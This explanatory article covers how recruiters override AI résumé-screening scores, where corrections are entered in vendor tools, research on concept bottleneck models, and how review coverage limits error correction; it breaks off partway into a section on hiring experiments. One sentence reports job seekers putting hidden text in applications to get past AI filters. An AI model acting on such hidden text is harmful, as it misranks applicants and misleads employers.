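# Recruiter overrides of AI screening scores: how they correct errors and what override rates show

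## How AI screening scores applicants, and what an override changes

Many employers use software to score applicants for a job before anyone reads their applications. This screening score may be a number, a colour, a fit group such as "strong match", or the share of the job's requirements that the applicant meets. Recruiters use the scores to decide whom to read first, whom to interview and whom to reject. A recruiter overrides a score by changing it, which many of these tools allow, or by making a decision that goes against it, such as interviewing someone with a low score.

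An override is the quickest way to correct a wrong score, and it takes no technical skill. It corrects one case but doesn't change the software or its settings, so how much overrides help depends on why scores go wrong and whether a person ever opens the wrongly scored applications.

### From application to decision

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes how automated screening typically works in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). A person submits a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The employer's system checks for certain words, skills or qualifications, then scores, ranks or filters the application. High scorers may go on to an interview, while applicants below a set threshold may be rejected before a recruiter sees their application.

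When someone applies for a job, the screening software first splits the résumé into fields such as employers, job titles, dates and qualifications. This is difficult because résumé layouts vary widely. Developers check the results field by field. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (2025), for example, compares the extracted fields with a set that people corrected by hand.

Next, the software compares the fields with the role profile, the full set of criteria and weights for the job. A criterion is one requirement that the software checks or scores separately. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, recruiters set the weights behind the "fit" scores many tools produce. Suppose the payroll profile gives 50 points for five years of payroll work, 30 for experience with the employer's payroll software and 20 for a professional qualification. The applicant has seven years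 of experience and knows the software but lacks the qualification, so the score is 50 + 30 + 0 = 80.

The employer can use that score to sort the applicants, so that recruiters start at the top and work down. Or it can set a cut-off, say 60, and reject, hide or leave unread everyone below it. A sorted list often works like a cut-off, because recruiters run out of time before they reach the bottom. The ICO frequently saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

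A person makes the final decision, but the software may have already determined most of the outcome. An article in Chief Talent Officer, a trade publication, gives the example of a job with 600 applicants. The screening tool rates 450 as weak, and the hiring manager never sees their applications. The manager reads the other 150, invites eight applicants to interview and offers one the job.

Some employers also ask yes/no questions at the start, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country. The ICO's *Key findings* treats these "kill questions" separately from scoring because they apply a fixed rule and don't evaluate the applicant.

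### Two ways of producing a score

The payroll example uses written criteria. Early systems checked such criteria by searching for exact keywords and counting them. Newer ones compare meanings, so an applicant can get credit for equivalent experience described in different words, as *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) explains. Increasingly, a large language model does the comparison. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a research system, the model receives an instruction, a list of evaluation criteria and a few sample résumés, then gives the applicant's résumé a quality score. *ConFit v3* (2026) instead prompts the model to check each résumé against the mandatory criteria in the job description, compare the candidates and rank them from best to worst. An applicant's rank therefore depends partly on who else is in the batch.

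Other tools use a model trained on data about past or current employees to estimate how well an applicant fits the pattern, instead of checking a written list of requirements. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about four million applications from 2018 to 2022 that went through pymetrics, a vendor of one such tool. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees served as examples. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and on average 41.8% of applicants for a position fell below the standard cut-off of 0.5.

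A reviewer who wants to correct a score based on written criteria can check it against the résumé, one requirement at a time. With a score from a trained model, the reviewer has much less to check, and if the score comes from games, the résumé may contain nothing relevant.

### How many employers use it, and for how many applicants

Estimates of how many organizations use AI vary widely. SHRM, a professional association for HR staff, surveyed more than 1,700 HR professionals in December 2025 and found that 39% of organizations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among organizations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR.

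Surveys by companies that sell hiring or job-search products give higher figures. iCIMS (2026), a vendor of recruiting software, reported that 69% of US companies used AI in recruiting, most often for screening. Resume Genius, which sells résumé-writing tools, found that 79% of US hiring managers worked at companies using AI somewhere in hiring, but only 35% said they used it to screen or rank applications (Bramwell, *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*). Greenhouse, another software vendor, also reported 79% in its autumn 2026 survey, with filtering as the typical use (TechRadar, *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*). Bommasani and colleagues cite over 90% of US employers, but for "hiring algorithms", a broader term that may include simple keyword filters. Loose wording probably explains part of the differences between these figures. In the iCIMS survey, 58% of recruiting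 leaders were unclear about the difference between AI and automation.

There is less doubt that application volumes have grown. The Institute of Student Employers, a UK membership body, has tracked graduate jobs since 1991. Its members received an average of 140 applications per vacancy in 2025, against 38 two decades earlier, as Tyler (2026), in *The application explosion*, reports. The figure for 2025-26 was 141, according to Times Higher Education's *Employers cut student work experience roles as demand rises*. Vendors' own data show higher numbers across the wider market:

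- Greenhouse counted about 242 applications per opening in 2025, nearly triple the 2017 level, as IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren't filtering out good IT candidates* notes. By July 2026, Fortune (2026) put the average on Greenhouse's platform at around 254.
- Ashby, a recruiting firm, reported roughly 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026).

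Greenhouse surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries and found that one application in 20 reaches an interview (The Irish Times, *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage*, 2026). Tyler describes employers responding to the volume of applications by using automated threshold scores to decide who progresses.

Recruiters have mixed feelings about the tools. Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), another vendor survey, found that only 21% of US recruiters were very confident that their systems were not rejecting qualified candidates. A quarter had no confidence in their AI systems, and 8% had no idea what their algorithms prioritized. But in Greenhouse's autumn 2026 survey, 36% of the teams using AI said it had found them candidates they would otherwise have overlooked. These figures are opinions rather than error rates, and an employer that never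 reads the applications below its cut-off has little basis for knowing how many qualified people are among them.

### Four sources of error

A scoring error can put a qualified applicant below the cut-off or an unqualified one above it. Either error can arise in at least four ways, some of which are much easier than others for a person reading the application to see.

**Misread data.** Suppose the payroll applicant's résumé has two columns, and the software loses the dates of the earlier job. It then finds two years of payroll work instead of seven. If the tool gives partial credit, the applicant gets two fifths of the 50 points for experience, and the total drops from 80 to 50, below the cut-off of 60. A reviewer who opens the original résumé can see the error at once, but one who looks only at the extracted fields cannot, because they omit the earlier job.

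The software can misjudge a criterion even when it has the right text. An applicant who "ran the monthly pay cycle for 400 staff" may get no credit from a keyword filter searching for "payroll". Language models handle such rewording better, but they have to deal with flattering descriptions. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which tests whether language models can classify seniority from résumés, points out that applicants often use positive framing or embellishment. In Greenhouse's 2025 survey, 41% of the 1,200 US job seekers admitted to putting hidden text in applications to get past AI filters. A careful reader can usually spot a misjudged criterion if the tool shows a result for each one. If it shows only a total, the reader has to guess which part went wrong.

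**An outdated or badly written role profile.** Suppose the employer replaced its payroll software last year, but the profile still awards 30 points for experience with the old system. The screening software then reads every résumé and applies the criteria correctly, but still ranks the wrong people first. The reviewer has to know the job to notice the mistake, because nothing in the application reveals it. Overly exact requirements seem to be a common problem. Chief Talent Officer cites an older study by Harvard Business School and Accenture, in which 88% of employers said their screening had excluded qualified high-skilled candidates for failing to meet the listed requirements exactly. For middle-skilled candidates, the share was 94%.

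A trained model may be right about most applicants and wrong about one. For example, if the current staff all did well on a timed game, the model may give a low score to a slower player who would have been just as good at the job. Mitchell Hoffman, an economist who studies hiring, notes in Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution* that employers have limited visibility into characteristics such as motivation, adaptability and teamwork. Reviewers have the same difficulty, so they usually can't see this error in the application. It may show up in an interview or on the job, but only if the applicant isn't rejected first.

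### An override beside the other remedies

A recruiter who opens the payroll applicant's résumé and notices the missing job can raise the score to 80 or just offer an interview. The employer has three other options with broader effects.

| Remedy | Who can do it | How fast it acts | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The recruiter or hiring manager reviewing the application | At once | One applicant for one job |
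| Editing the role profile | The recruiter, or whoever is responsible for the profile | From the next scoring | All later applicants for the job, and earlier ones if the employer rescores them |
| Moving the cut-off | Usually a recruiting lead or system administrator | At once | Everyone whose score lies between the old and new cut-offs |
| Retraining the model | Usually the vendor, with data from the employer | Weeks or months | Everyone the model scores, possibly at several employers |

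Editing the profile is the obvious fix for a bad profile. It can also help when the tool misjudges a criterion, if clearer wording would have prevented the mistake. Erin Bortz, who manages recruiting at the cybersecurity company Huntress, described this kind of editing to IT Brew. The tool suggests criteria from a job description, and Bortz may add others, such as technical search engine optimization for a marketing job, before reviewing the results again. The team also sets the weight of each criterion. None of these changes would help the payroll applicant, whose job history was lost.

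Lowering the cut-off from 60 to 50 would let recruiters see that applicant, along with everyone else who scored from 50 to 59, including people whose low scores were right. A lower cut-off excludes fewer suitable applicants, but it lets through more unsuitable ones and gives recruiters more to read. It doesn't correct any scores. Employers do not always choose a cut-off deliberately. Chief Talent Officer describes how a tool that starts by summarizing résumés may later rank them. Someone then sets a cut-off because the volume is overwhelming, and eventually that cut-off triggers automatic rejection emails.

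Retraining changes the model itself, but it is slow and the employer rarely controls it. According to IT Brew, the consultancy West Monroe spent six months comparing an AI tool for finding candidates, from the vendor Gem, with its own manual selection. The tool had left out people whom the human reviewers preferred, so West Monroe worked with Gem to adjust the algorithm. If a language model scores applicants against written criteria, someone can rewrite the instructions or swap the sample résumés, which should be much faster than retraining. The vendor normally has to fix faults in data extraction.

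An override can correct any of the four errors for one applicant if a reviewer notices it, but its main limit is that it doesn't fix the cause. The next applicant with a two-column résumé will lose the same years of experience, and another recruiter will have to open the file and notice. This limit also applies across employers that share a model. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 pymetrics models in use at more than one company, so an applicant rejected by the model at one company was also rejected by it at the others. The vendor also stored game results and reused them for applications within the next 330 days. Even if a recruiter at the first company had overridden the recommendation, the second company would still have received the original one.

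### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Reviewers also make mistakes when they work with scores. One is automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. For example, a recruiter opens the payroll applicant's résumé, which clearly lists the earlier job, and still rejects the applicant because the score is 50.

The ICO describes a related case in which a tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and the hiring manager is trained to review all of the scores. The manager concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The cause may be automation bias or just a shortage of time, but either way the manager rejects the red candidates without weighing the evidence in their applications.

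Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is the better guide, often after seeing it err. A recruiter who has found two misread résumés might stop trusting the scores and start advancing applicants whose low scores were correct. Hoffman's research gives some reason to worry about this. Managers who frequently hired against a job test's recommendations tended to hire people who left sooner, although this was not true of every manager. The finding does not establish the managers' motives, and Hoffman notes that managers override when they believe they know something extra about a candidate.

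Automation bias leads recruiters to override too few scores, and algorithm aversion leads them to override too many, so the number of overrides alone doesn't show whether recruiters are using good judgment. A general policy of putting recruiters' judgment ahead of the AI's doesn't show this either. In the iCIMS survey, recruiters' judgment prevailed in 58% of organizations when it conflicted with the AI's recommendation, but a conflict arises only after a recruiter has looked at the application and formed a different view.

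## Where a reviewer enters the correction

A recruiter who finds a wrong score can correct it at one of four points: the data extracted from the résumé, the result for one criterion, the total score, or the decision to advance or reject. Most products offer only some of these options. The choice affects what the software recalculates, what the next reader of the application sees, and whether anyone can tell later what the AI got wrong.

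Suppose a company scores applicants for a call-centre team leader job on four criteria, each from 0 to 100, with a cut-off of 65. One applicant's last job title was "shift coordinator". The résumé mentions supervising eleven people, but the software gives only 30 for managing staff. A recruiter reads the résumé and decides the score should be 75.

| Criterion | Weight | AI's score | Points | Corrected score | Points |
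|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service experience | 40% | 80 | 32 | 80 | 32 |
| Managing staff | 30% | 30 | 9 | 75 | 22.5 |
| Scheduling software | 20% | 70 | 14 | 70 | 14 |
| Written English | 10% | 60 | 6 | 60 | 6 |
| Total | 100% | | 61 | | 74.5 |

The correction adds 45 points to one criterion weighted at 30%. This raises the applicant's total by 13.5 points, from below the cut-off to well above it.

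### The extracted data

The software may have lost the line about the eleven people when it split the résumé into fields. In that case, the most thorough correction is to restore the line and rescore the résumé. The software then recalculates every criterion that uses the line, so the score for customer service might rise too.

Several vendors allow corrections through an updated résumé. AI Match, a beta feature from the recruiting software company Hireology, refreshes results automatically when an applicant updates the résumé or application. Hirebridge's *Release Notes* (2025) describe a "Rescore" button for use after someone updates a résumé or job description. Spark Hire warns users that results may no longer be relevant after such a change and that they will need to run the review again. Until they do, anyone who opens the application sees a score based on the earlier version.

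Rescoring can leave a poor record of the error, because the next reader sees complete data and a sensible score. If the history shows only an updated résumé and a new score, the reader can't tell whether someone corrected an error or the applicant added a new job.

Many tools flag résumés they can't read at all. Greenhouse labels these applicants "Needs manual review", and HiredScore, a Workday product that grades applicants from A to D, gives them no grade. These labels don't identify résumés that the software read badly. HiredScore's candidate profile shows the extracted version on one tab and the original file on another, according to Workday's product manual (2026). A recruiter who looks only at the extracted version won't notice that a line is missing from it.

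### One criterion

If the software had the right text but scored it wrongly, the recruiter can correct the score for that criterion, and the software can then recalculate the total. Maki, which sells AI-scored assessments and screenings, allows only this kind of override, as Penda explains in *Overriding an AI-generated score*. Users open one of the dimensions that the AI scored, enter a new value from 0 to 100 and must give a reason. Maki then recalculates the overall score and, for language tests, the applicant's proficiency level.

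The next reader sees the new score, the original AI score, the reason for the change and the name of the person who made it. Users can override a score repeatedly, and the history keeps every version. These details are a good record of the AI's error because they show where the reviewer disagreed, by how much and why.

CareerPuck's AI interview tool works similarly and rates each answer strong, fair or weak. According to Cooper's *Interpreting AI Evaluations scoring*, a reviewer can change a rating from a drop-down list, which also updates the overall score, and add notes in a text field. The reviewer can also tick a separate checkbox, "Flag AI score", to ask the vendor to review the automated grade. The checkbox is useful because it separates AI errors from ratings changed for other reasons.

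Hireology marks each requirement as found, missing or unclear, and reviewers can change any of these marks. Its log keeps the AI's results and each manual change, including who made it and when, but Hireology doesn't mention a field for the reason.

Ashby's software marks each criterion as met, not met or undecided, and shows the percentage of criteria that each applicant meets. Ashby's help page, *AI-Assisted Application Review*, explains how to flag an evaluation as incorrect or misleading, but doesn't mention any change to the displayed result or the percentage. In the launch announcement, *Manage inbound application volume with AI-Assisted Application Review*, Ramirez writes that users can "flag, report, and override the analysis", but doesn't explain what the screen shows afterwards either. The flag may therefore only report the error. An employer can find out by flagging an evaluation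 in a test application and comparing the status and percentage before and after.

Some tools show results for each criterion but let reviewers correct only a higher-level result. In August 2026, Workday (2026) announced an optional version of HiredScore in which a language model judges each qualification separately. Recruiters can see which requirements the applicant met and how each one affected the grade, but the correction Workday documents is a change to the whole grade.

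### The total score

In HiredScore, a recruiter opens the candidate's profile, selects "Change Grade" and gives a reason, which appears in a tooltip. Dayforce, another large HR software vendor, also lets users assign a new letter grade if they disagree with the AI's (*View Candidate Grades*, 2025). Greenhouse uses weighted criteria, which it calls a calibration, to sort applicants into match categories from strong to limited. The recruiter can override the category with a button under the match summary.

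When a reviewer changes only the total, the software has nothing to recalculate. If the call centre's recruiter types in a total of 74.5, the next reader still sees 30 for managing staff, and the scores for the four criteria no longer add up to the total. The reader can tell that the recruiter disagreed with the software, but not which part of the score was wrong, unless the recruiter gave a written reason.

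Overriding only the total also causes problems if the criteria later change. Suppose the company decides that managing staff matters most and raises its weight to 60%, with the others at 20%, 10% and 10%. With the corrected score for that criterion, the applicant's new total is 16 + 45 + 7 + 6 = 74. With the AI's original score of 30, it would be 47. If the recruiter had changed only the total, the software would have to keep the outdated 74.5 or recalculate from the AI's scores and show 47. Greenhouse assigns new match scores to everyone in the application review stage after someone edits the calibration. It doesn't state whether earlier overrides survive, so an employer should test this before relying on them.

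Applicants whom Greenhouse labels "Needs manual review" stay in that category until a user gives them a score. Some are there because they opted out of AI screening, so their scores do not correct an AI error. Greenhouse's *Operational readiness guide* counts these scores as overrides, together with corrections of missing or misinterpreted information. An employer that wants to count AI errors has to count the corrections separately.

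### The decision to advance or reject

The recruiter can also leave the score at 61 and invite the applicant to interview. The next reader then sees a low score for someone who has advanced. The record shows a disagreement, but not whether the AI made a mistake.

Sometimes leaving the grade unchanged is the most accurate way to record what happened. Workday's manual gives the example of an engineering job that asks for a master's degree and 10 years of experience. A recruiter prefers an applicant with a bachelor's degree and 8 years of more relevant experience, whom HiredScore graded C. The grade correctly reflects the employer's stated requirements, so changing it would wrongly record an AI error.

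Metaview's software sorts applicants into match categories, and recruiters correct its errors mainly when they decide whether to progress or reject an applicant. Before deciding, they see the category, a rating for each core skill and the written reasoning. In a separate guide, Metaview recommends that recruiters write one sentence on what the rating missed when they make the decision. The sentence should refer to a criterion in the role profile or name one that the profile lacks. Recruiters who can't write it should ask the hiring manager before overriding.

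One of Metaview's own settings could undermine this advice by letting employers choose a default rejection reason, which the software applies automatically to each rejected applicant. If a recruiter rejects a strong match and leaves the default in place, the record won't show the recruiter's reason.

A recruiter's decision normally doesn't change the model, but some tools learn from decisions. According to Dayforce's *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* (2025), the grading AI treats applicants whom recruiters move forward as positive examples and those they decline before an interview as negative ones. It starts learning once a job has enough data, typically 20 examples of each kind. Advancing the shift coordinator would then help to correct the model. Rejecting similar applicants because of their low grades would reinforce the error, since the model would learn from rejections it had caused.

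### Other applicants with the same error

Suppose twelve other shift coordinators applied for the call centre job, and the software underrated their management experience in the same way. Their scores stay the same when the recruiter corrects the first applicant's. If each of them also lost 13.5 points, any who scored at least 51.5 but less than 65 are below the cut-off only because of the error.

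These applicants are easier to find when the tool gives a separate result for each criterion. In Ashby, a recruiter can filter for everyone with a particular status on one criterion, and Metaview can sort applicants by a single skill. The recruiter still has to read the applications and correct their results one by one.

Rewording the criterion, so that supervising staff counts under any job title, could help all twelve at once. Whether it does depends on the product:

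- Ashby re-evaluates all active applicants when someone saves the new criteria and selects that option.
- Greenhouse rescores everyone in the application review stage, but not those who have moved beyond it.
- Hyring applies the change only to future screenings, as Hyring's *Can I add or modify screening criteria* explains, so the twelve would keep their old scores.

An employer that has already rejected some of the twelve should check whether rescoring includes them.

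In CareerPuck's résumé-matching tool, a recruiter who disagrees with a score clicks a thumbs-down icon and explains why, according to Cooper's *Applicant Match 2.0*. The software uses the comment to suggest new criteria that would apply to everyone, and the score changes after the recruiter reviews and saves them. This can correct a shared error quickly, but it is the wrong remedy for a mistake that affects only one person. Whether repeated overrides justify a new profile is a separate decision.

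### Concept bottleneck models

Machine-learning researchers have studied corrections to intermediate judgements in more detail. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) sets out the basic approach. In a concept bottleneck model, a concept detector estimates features that people can understand, and a final predictor uses those features to produce the answer. A person who sees a wrong feature can replace its value, and the predictor runs again without retraining.

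*Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives the example of a detector that wrongly detects dots in an image of unmarked skin. The user changes the value for "dots" from 1 to 0, and the final predictor uses the new value. The detector turns an input x into a list of concept values c, and the predictor calculates h(c), so the user's correction changes c but not h.

The call centre's scoring formula works the same way, with h(c) = 0.4c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.2c₃ + 0.1c₄. Since the total depends only on the four criteria, correcting one always changes the total predictably. If a tool instead asks a language model for an overall rating and a separate explanation, changing "not met" to "met" in the explanation might not change the rating.

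Koh and colleagues showed cases in which correcting a single concept also corrected the prediction. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), adding one correct concept to each image's text description raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points across the datasets, with no change to the classifier. The images came from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong. For flower images, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8%.

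The corrections behind these figures were always right, because the researchers took the added concepts from the correct answers, which a recruiter doesn't have. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) also simulated corrections by inserting true values, and accuracy rose with each additional group of concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tested wrong corrections too, and found that the more a model relied on its concepts, the more it gained from right corrections and lost from wrong ones. If a scoring tool responds fully to reviewers' corrections, their mistakes will therefore also fully affect its scores.

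The benefit of corrections also depends on how the model is designed. Koh and colleagues found that training the final predictor separately, on true concept values, gave better results once they had corrected all ten concepts. Without corrections, this version did slightly worse because it had to use the detector's imperfect estimates. They also found that models with similar accuracy could differ in how much they benefited from corrections. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore not enough to show how well a tool responds to overrides.

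*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out a further problem in earlier models, where correcting one concept didn't correct others closely linked to it. The paper's own method updates the linked concepts automatically. In the call centre example, the screening software may also have underrated the applicant's experience with scheduling software because it misunderstood the coordinator role. Correcting only the score for managing staff would leave that error in place.

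*Measuring What Matters* directs corrections to the concepts most likely to change the prediction, which is useful when a reviewer has time to check only one criterion. For the shift coordinator, a perfect score for managing staff would add 21 points to the total, compared with 8 for customer service, 6 for scheduling software and 4 for written English, so the recruiter should probably check managing staff first.

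People don't always use these controls to correct errors. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts' changes were almost evenly split between correcting errors and adjusting features. Lay participants who worked with an accurate model mostly made adjustments, apparently to learn how the model responded. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) found that participants' odds of changing a concept were about five times higher when the model had made a mistake. But its regression results imply that a typical participant changed a concept in only about 12% of trials with a mistake and about 3% of trials without one. A hiring tool that lets recruiters experiment with scores should keep those experiments separate from saved corrections.

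### Designing the correction form

When the total comes from separate criteria, it usually makes sense to correct the criterion. The software can then still use the correction if the weights change, and the record shows which judgement was wrong. But a reviewer can still work backwards from the result they want. The shift coordinator needs only 44 for managing staff to pass the cut-off, so a reviewer could enter 44 without believing it. Some scores, such as the game-based scores from pymetrics, have no parts that a reviewer can sensibly correct, so an employer needs a way to change the total or make a decision that goes against it.

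A reviewer's score can either replace the AI's or appear beside it. Replacing it keeps the list simple, but if the software deletes the original, nobody can study the error later. Showing both preserves the original, but it may still influence the next reader. Ashby averages the human reviewers' ratings separately from the AI's percentage, so an applicant whom reviewers rate highly can remain near the bottom of a list sorted by the AI's result. With either design, the corrected score should determine the applicant's place in the list, and the original should stay in the history.

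Reason fields involve a similar compromise. Free text can capture details such as "supervised eleven people, listed under shift coordinator", but someone has to read and group the comments to find a pattern. Software can count listed reasons immediately, and Dayforce's grading AI uses data on the type of reason for declining an applicant. A list is only useful if its options distinguish between causes. A short list could cover misread data, a misjudged criterion, an outdated requirement and information from outside the application, with a text field for details. Some systems don't ask for a reason. *Overriding min quals and final ratings for applicants on an applicant list*, from OPM, the US government's personnel office, explains how to change an applicant's final rating in the federal hiring system. The steps go straight from choosing the new rating to saving it.

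More people can often correct a single score than can change the scoring criteria. In Maki, every role except Interviewer can override a score. In Hireology, anyone who can see the results can, including hiring managers assigned to the job. Broad access makes it easier for people who know the work to correct errors, but more people need training. In Ashby, only administrators with the right access can change a job's criteria, and Greenhouse has separate permissions for viewing scores, creating calibrations and editing calibrations. Employers can also limit how often reviewers override scores or how far they can change them.

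The number of clicks matters when recruiters work quickly. Ramirez reports that Jim Miller, a vice president at Ashby, reviewed 1,500 applications in six hours with the company's tool, or about 14 seconds each. At that speed, a one-minute correction takes as long as reviewing four more applications. Agreeing with the AI can be much faster. In HiredScore, a recruiter can change the status of many applicants at once but has to open each profile separately to change a grade. A correction form should therefore be short and easy to reach from the résumé. Requiring a reason for a correction is still worthwhile, but employers could also require one when a recruiter rejects a whole group, so that following the score isn't always easier.

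## Whether reviewers open wrong scores and notice the errors

Recruiters can correct a wrong score only if they open the application and notice the error. Review coverage is the share of scored applications that a person opens and reads, and the detection rate is the share of wrong scores in those opened applications that the reviewer overrides. If a recruiter opens half of the wrongly scored applications and notices half of the errors in them, three quarters of the wrong scores stay uncorrected.

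### Which applications recruiters open

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, covers more than 30 employers that talked to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. They took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so they may be more careful than the average employer. Even so, the ICO concluded that many employers using these tools were probably making some decisions without meaningful human involvement.

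Most of the employers that spoke to the ICO said hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose by hand who went on to the next stage. But they couldn't consistently show what stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were a lot of applications. In the ICO's example of applicants rated red, amber or green, the manager could see every applicant's answers but only glanced at the red applicants and reviewed at most some of the amber ones.

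Applicants for the same job can get different treatment. A manager may weigh one person's score, profile and answers, then reject the next person with a click because the score is low. A click log would show a human decision in both cases, so an employer measuring review coverage needs to count the applications that someone actually read. The time spent on each application is a rough guide.

The ICO also describes a better process, in which a recruiter reviews every applicant's score, profile and interview answers, can consult the CVs, and then decides on each person. But it also cites a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% automated rejections entirely, with no recruiter needed to approve them.

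### Why wrongly low scores go uncorrected

Suppose a hospital receives 500 applications for a ward administrator's job, and 100 of them score above the cut-off. The recruiter opens all 100, plus 20 of the 400 below it. One score in ten is wrong both above and below the cut-off, and the recruiter notices 60% of the errors in the applications they open.

| | Above the cut-off | Below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
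| Applications | 100 | 400 |
| Wrong scores | 10 | 40 |
| Review coverage | 100% | 5% |
| Wrong scores opened | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong scores corrected | 6 | About 1 |

The recruiter corrects 60% of the wrongly high scores but only about 3% of the wrongly low ones. A recruiter who noticed every error would correct four more scores above the cut-off but only one more below it. The hospital's overall coverage of 24% does not show this difference, so employers should measure coverage separately on each side of the cut-off.

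Later stages of hiring widen the gap. An interviewer may notice that an applicant with a wrongly high score lacks experience, but an applicant with a wrongly low score is rejected, and the employer never finds out how that person would have done. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because employers see outcomes only for applicants they advanced or hired. It can also mislead recruiters, who regularly meet unqualified people the software rated highly and almost never meet qualified people it rated poorly. They may conclude that the software is too generous.

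### Ways to open more low scores

Suppose the hospital's recruiter has time to read 60 of the low-scoring applications instead of 20. The recruiter could pick 60 at random or the 60 closest to the cut-off. The hospital could also remove the cut-off and have someone read every application. The table assumes that 15 of the 60 closest scores are wrong, because small scoring errors matter most near the cut-off.

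| Remedy | Low scores opened | Wrong scores among them | Corrected at 60% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 60 | 6 | About 4 |
| Scores closest to the cut-off | 60 | 15 | 9 |
| No cut-off, everything read | 400 | 40 | 24 |

Reading borderline cases usually corrects the most scores per hour, but it misses large errors. If the software loses an applicant's whole job history, the score can drop from near the top to near the bottom. A band covering only the five points below the cut-off of 60 would miss even the payroll applicant whose score fell from 80 to 50.

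Some employers may prefer to send a person the cases where the software reports the least confidence. This works only if that confidence reflects how likely the software is to be right. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, had the language model GPT-4 screen entries to a health innovation competition and give a percentage for its confidence on each criterion. They set the pass mark at 75%, but describe this threshold as somewhat arbitrary and warn that the percentages are not true probabilities. The same entry could also get a different result on another run. An employer could therefore score each application twice and send a person the ones whose results differ. This would find inconsistent results, but not errors that the software makes every time.

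Reading a **random sample** corrects few scores, but it is the only one of the three methods that lets the recruiter estimate how many errors are below the cut-off without reading every application. If the recruiter finds four wrong scores in a sample of 60, the best estimate is about 27 among all 400. With such a small sample, the true number could plausibly be from about 10 to 65, or higher if the recruiter missed some errors. The software should choose the sample, because recruiters would probably open the applications that look promising, which would make the error rate seem higher than it is. A sensible compromise is to spend most of the time on borderline cases and keep some for a random sample.

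Removing the cut-off lets reviewers see every applicant, but they may not read to the end of the list. Reading 400 applications at one minute each takes nearly seven hours, which may be reasonable for one senior job but not for dozens of openings a month.

Recruiters can also look for candidates without using the score. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 jobs handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each job, the recruiter was shown a list of candidates that AI recommended and could check it or skip it. Either way, the recruiter could then search a database of more than 180,000 CVs using keywords and filters. On average, recruiters viewed about 106 CVs and contacted 23 people per job.

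The lists with the fairest gender balance came from recruiters who checked the recommendations first and then searched manually. The recruiters chose which jobs to use the recommendations for, so other differences between the jobs may explain part of this result. The study also didn't measure whether recruiters found people the AI had wrongly left out. But it shows that a manual search can be a routine part of the work. The hospital's recruiter, for example, could search the low-scoring applications for "ward clerk" and read whatever came up.

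### A glitch at a child-welfare hotline

Opening an application helps only if the reviewer can tell that the score is wrong. The most encouraging evidence that reviewers can do this comes from outside hiring. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to score risk from 1 to 20. The tool marks the cases with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home as mandatory investigations, and call workers need a supervisor's approval to drop one.

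Some of the scores were wrong because a technical glitch made database queries return zeros for information that was in the records. The researchers recalculated the scores and found that most of the ones the staff had seen were the same or close, but some were far too low or too high.

Call workers investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked wrongly. They were more likely to reject wrong marks, but they still followed most of them.

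The difference was much larger when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, call workers investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had underestimated, compared with about 30% of the others. If they had relied only on the score, the two rates would have been the same. They were about as likely to investigate cases that should have been mandatory whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

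Later decisions suggest the call workers had good reasons. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families in the 11 to 15 range, compared with 15% of the others. Call workers were less successful when scores were too high. The highest range was the only one where they were less likely to investigate overestimated cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the staff could judge cases without relying on the score. They had heard or read the details of the call, which the tool did not use. They could also look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool had received zeros. They had time to check, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers couldn't test these explanations separately because they analysed past decisions rather than running an experiment.

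Unlike many recruiters, the hotline's call workers considered every case in the study, even those with low scores. This may be why they were good at catching scores that were too low, an error that recruiters rarely get a chance to see.

### Experiments with hiring decisions

The results from hiring are less encouraging. The University of Washington study *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) asked 528 people to choose applicants for 16 occupations. The participants came from an online research platform, and many had little hiring experience. In each round, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four applicants were about equally qualified, two White and two from another racial group, and the fifth was clearly unqualified.

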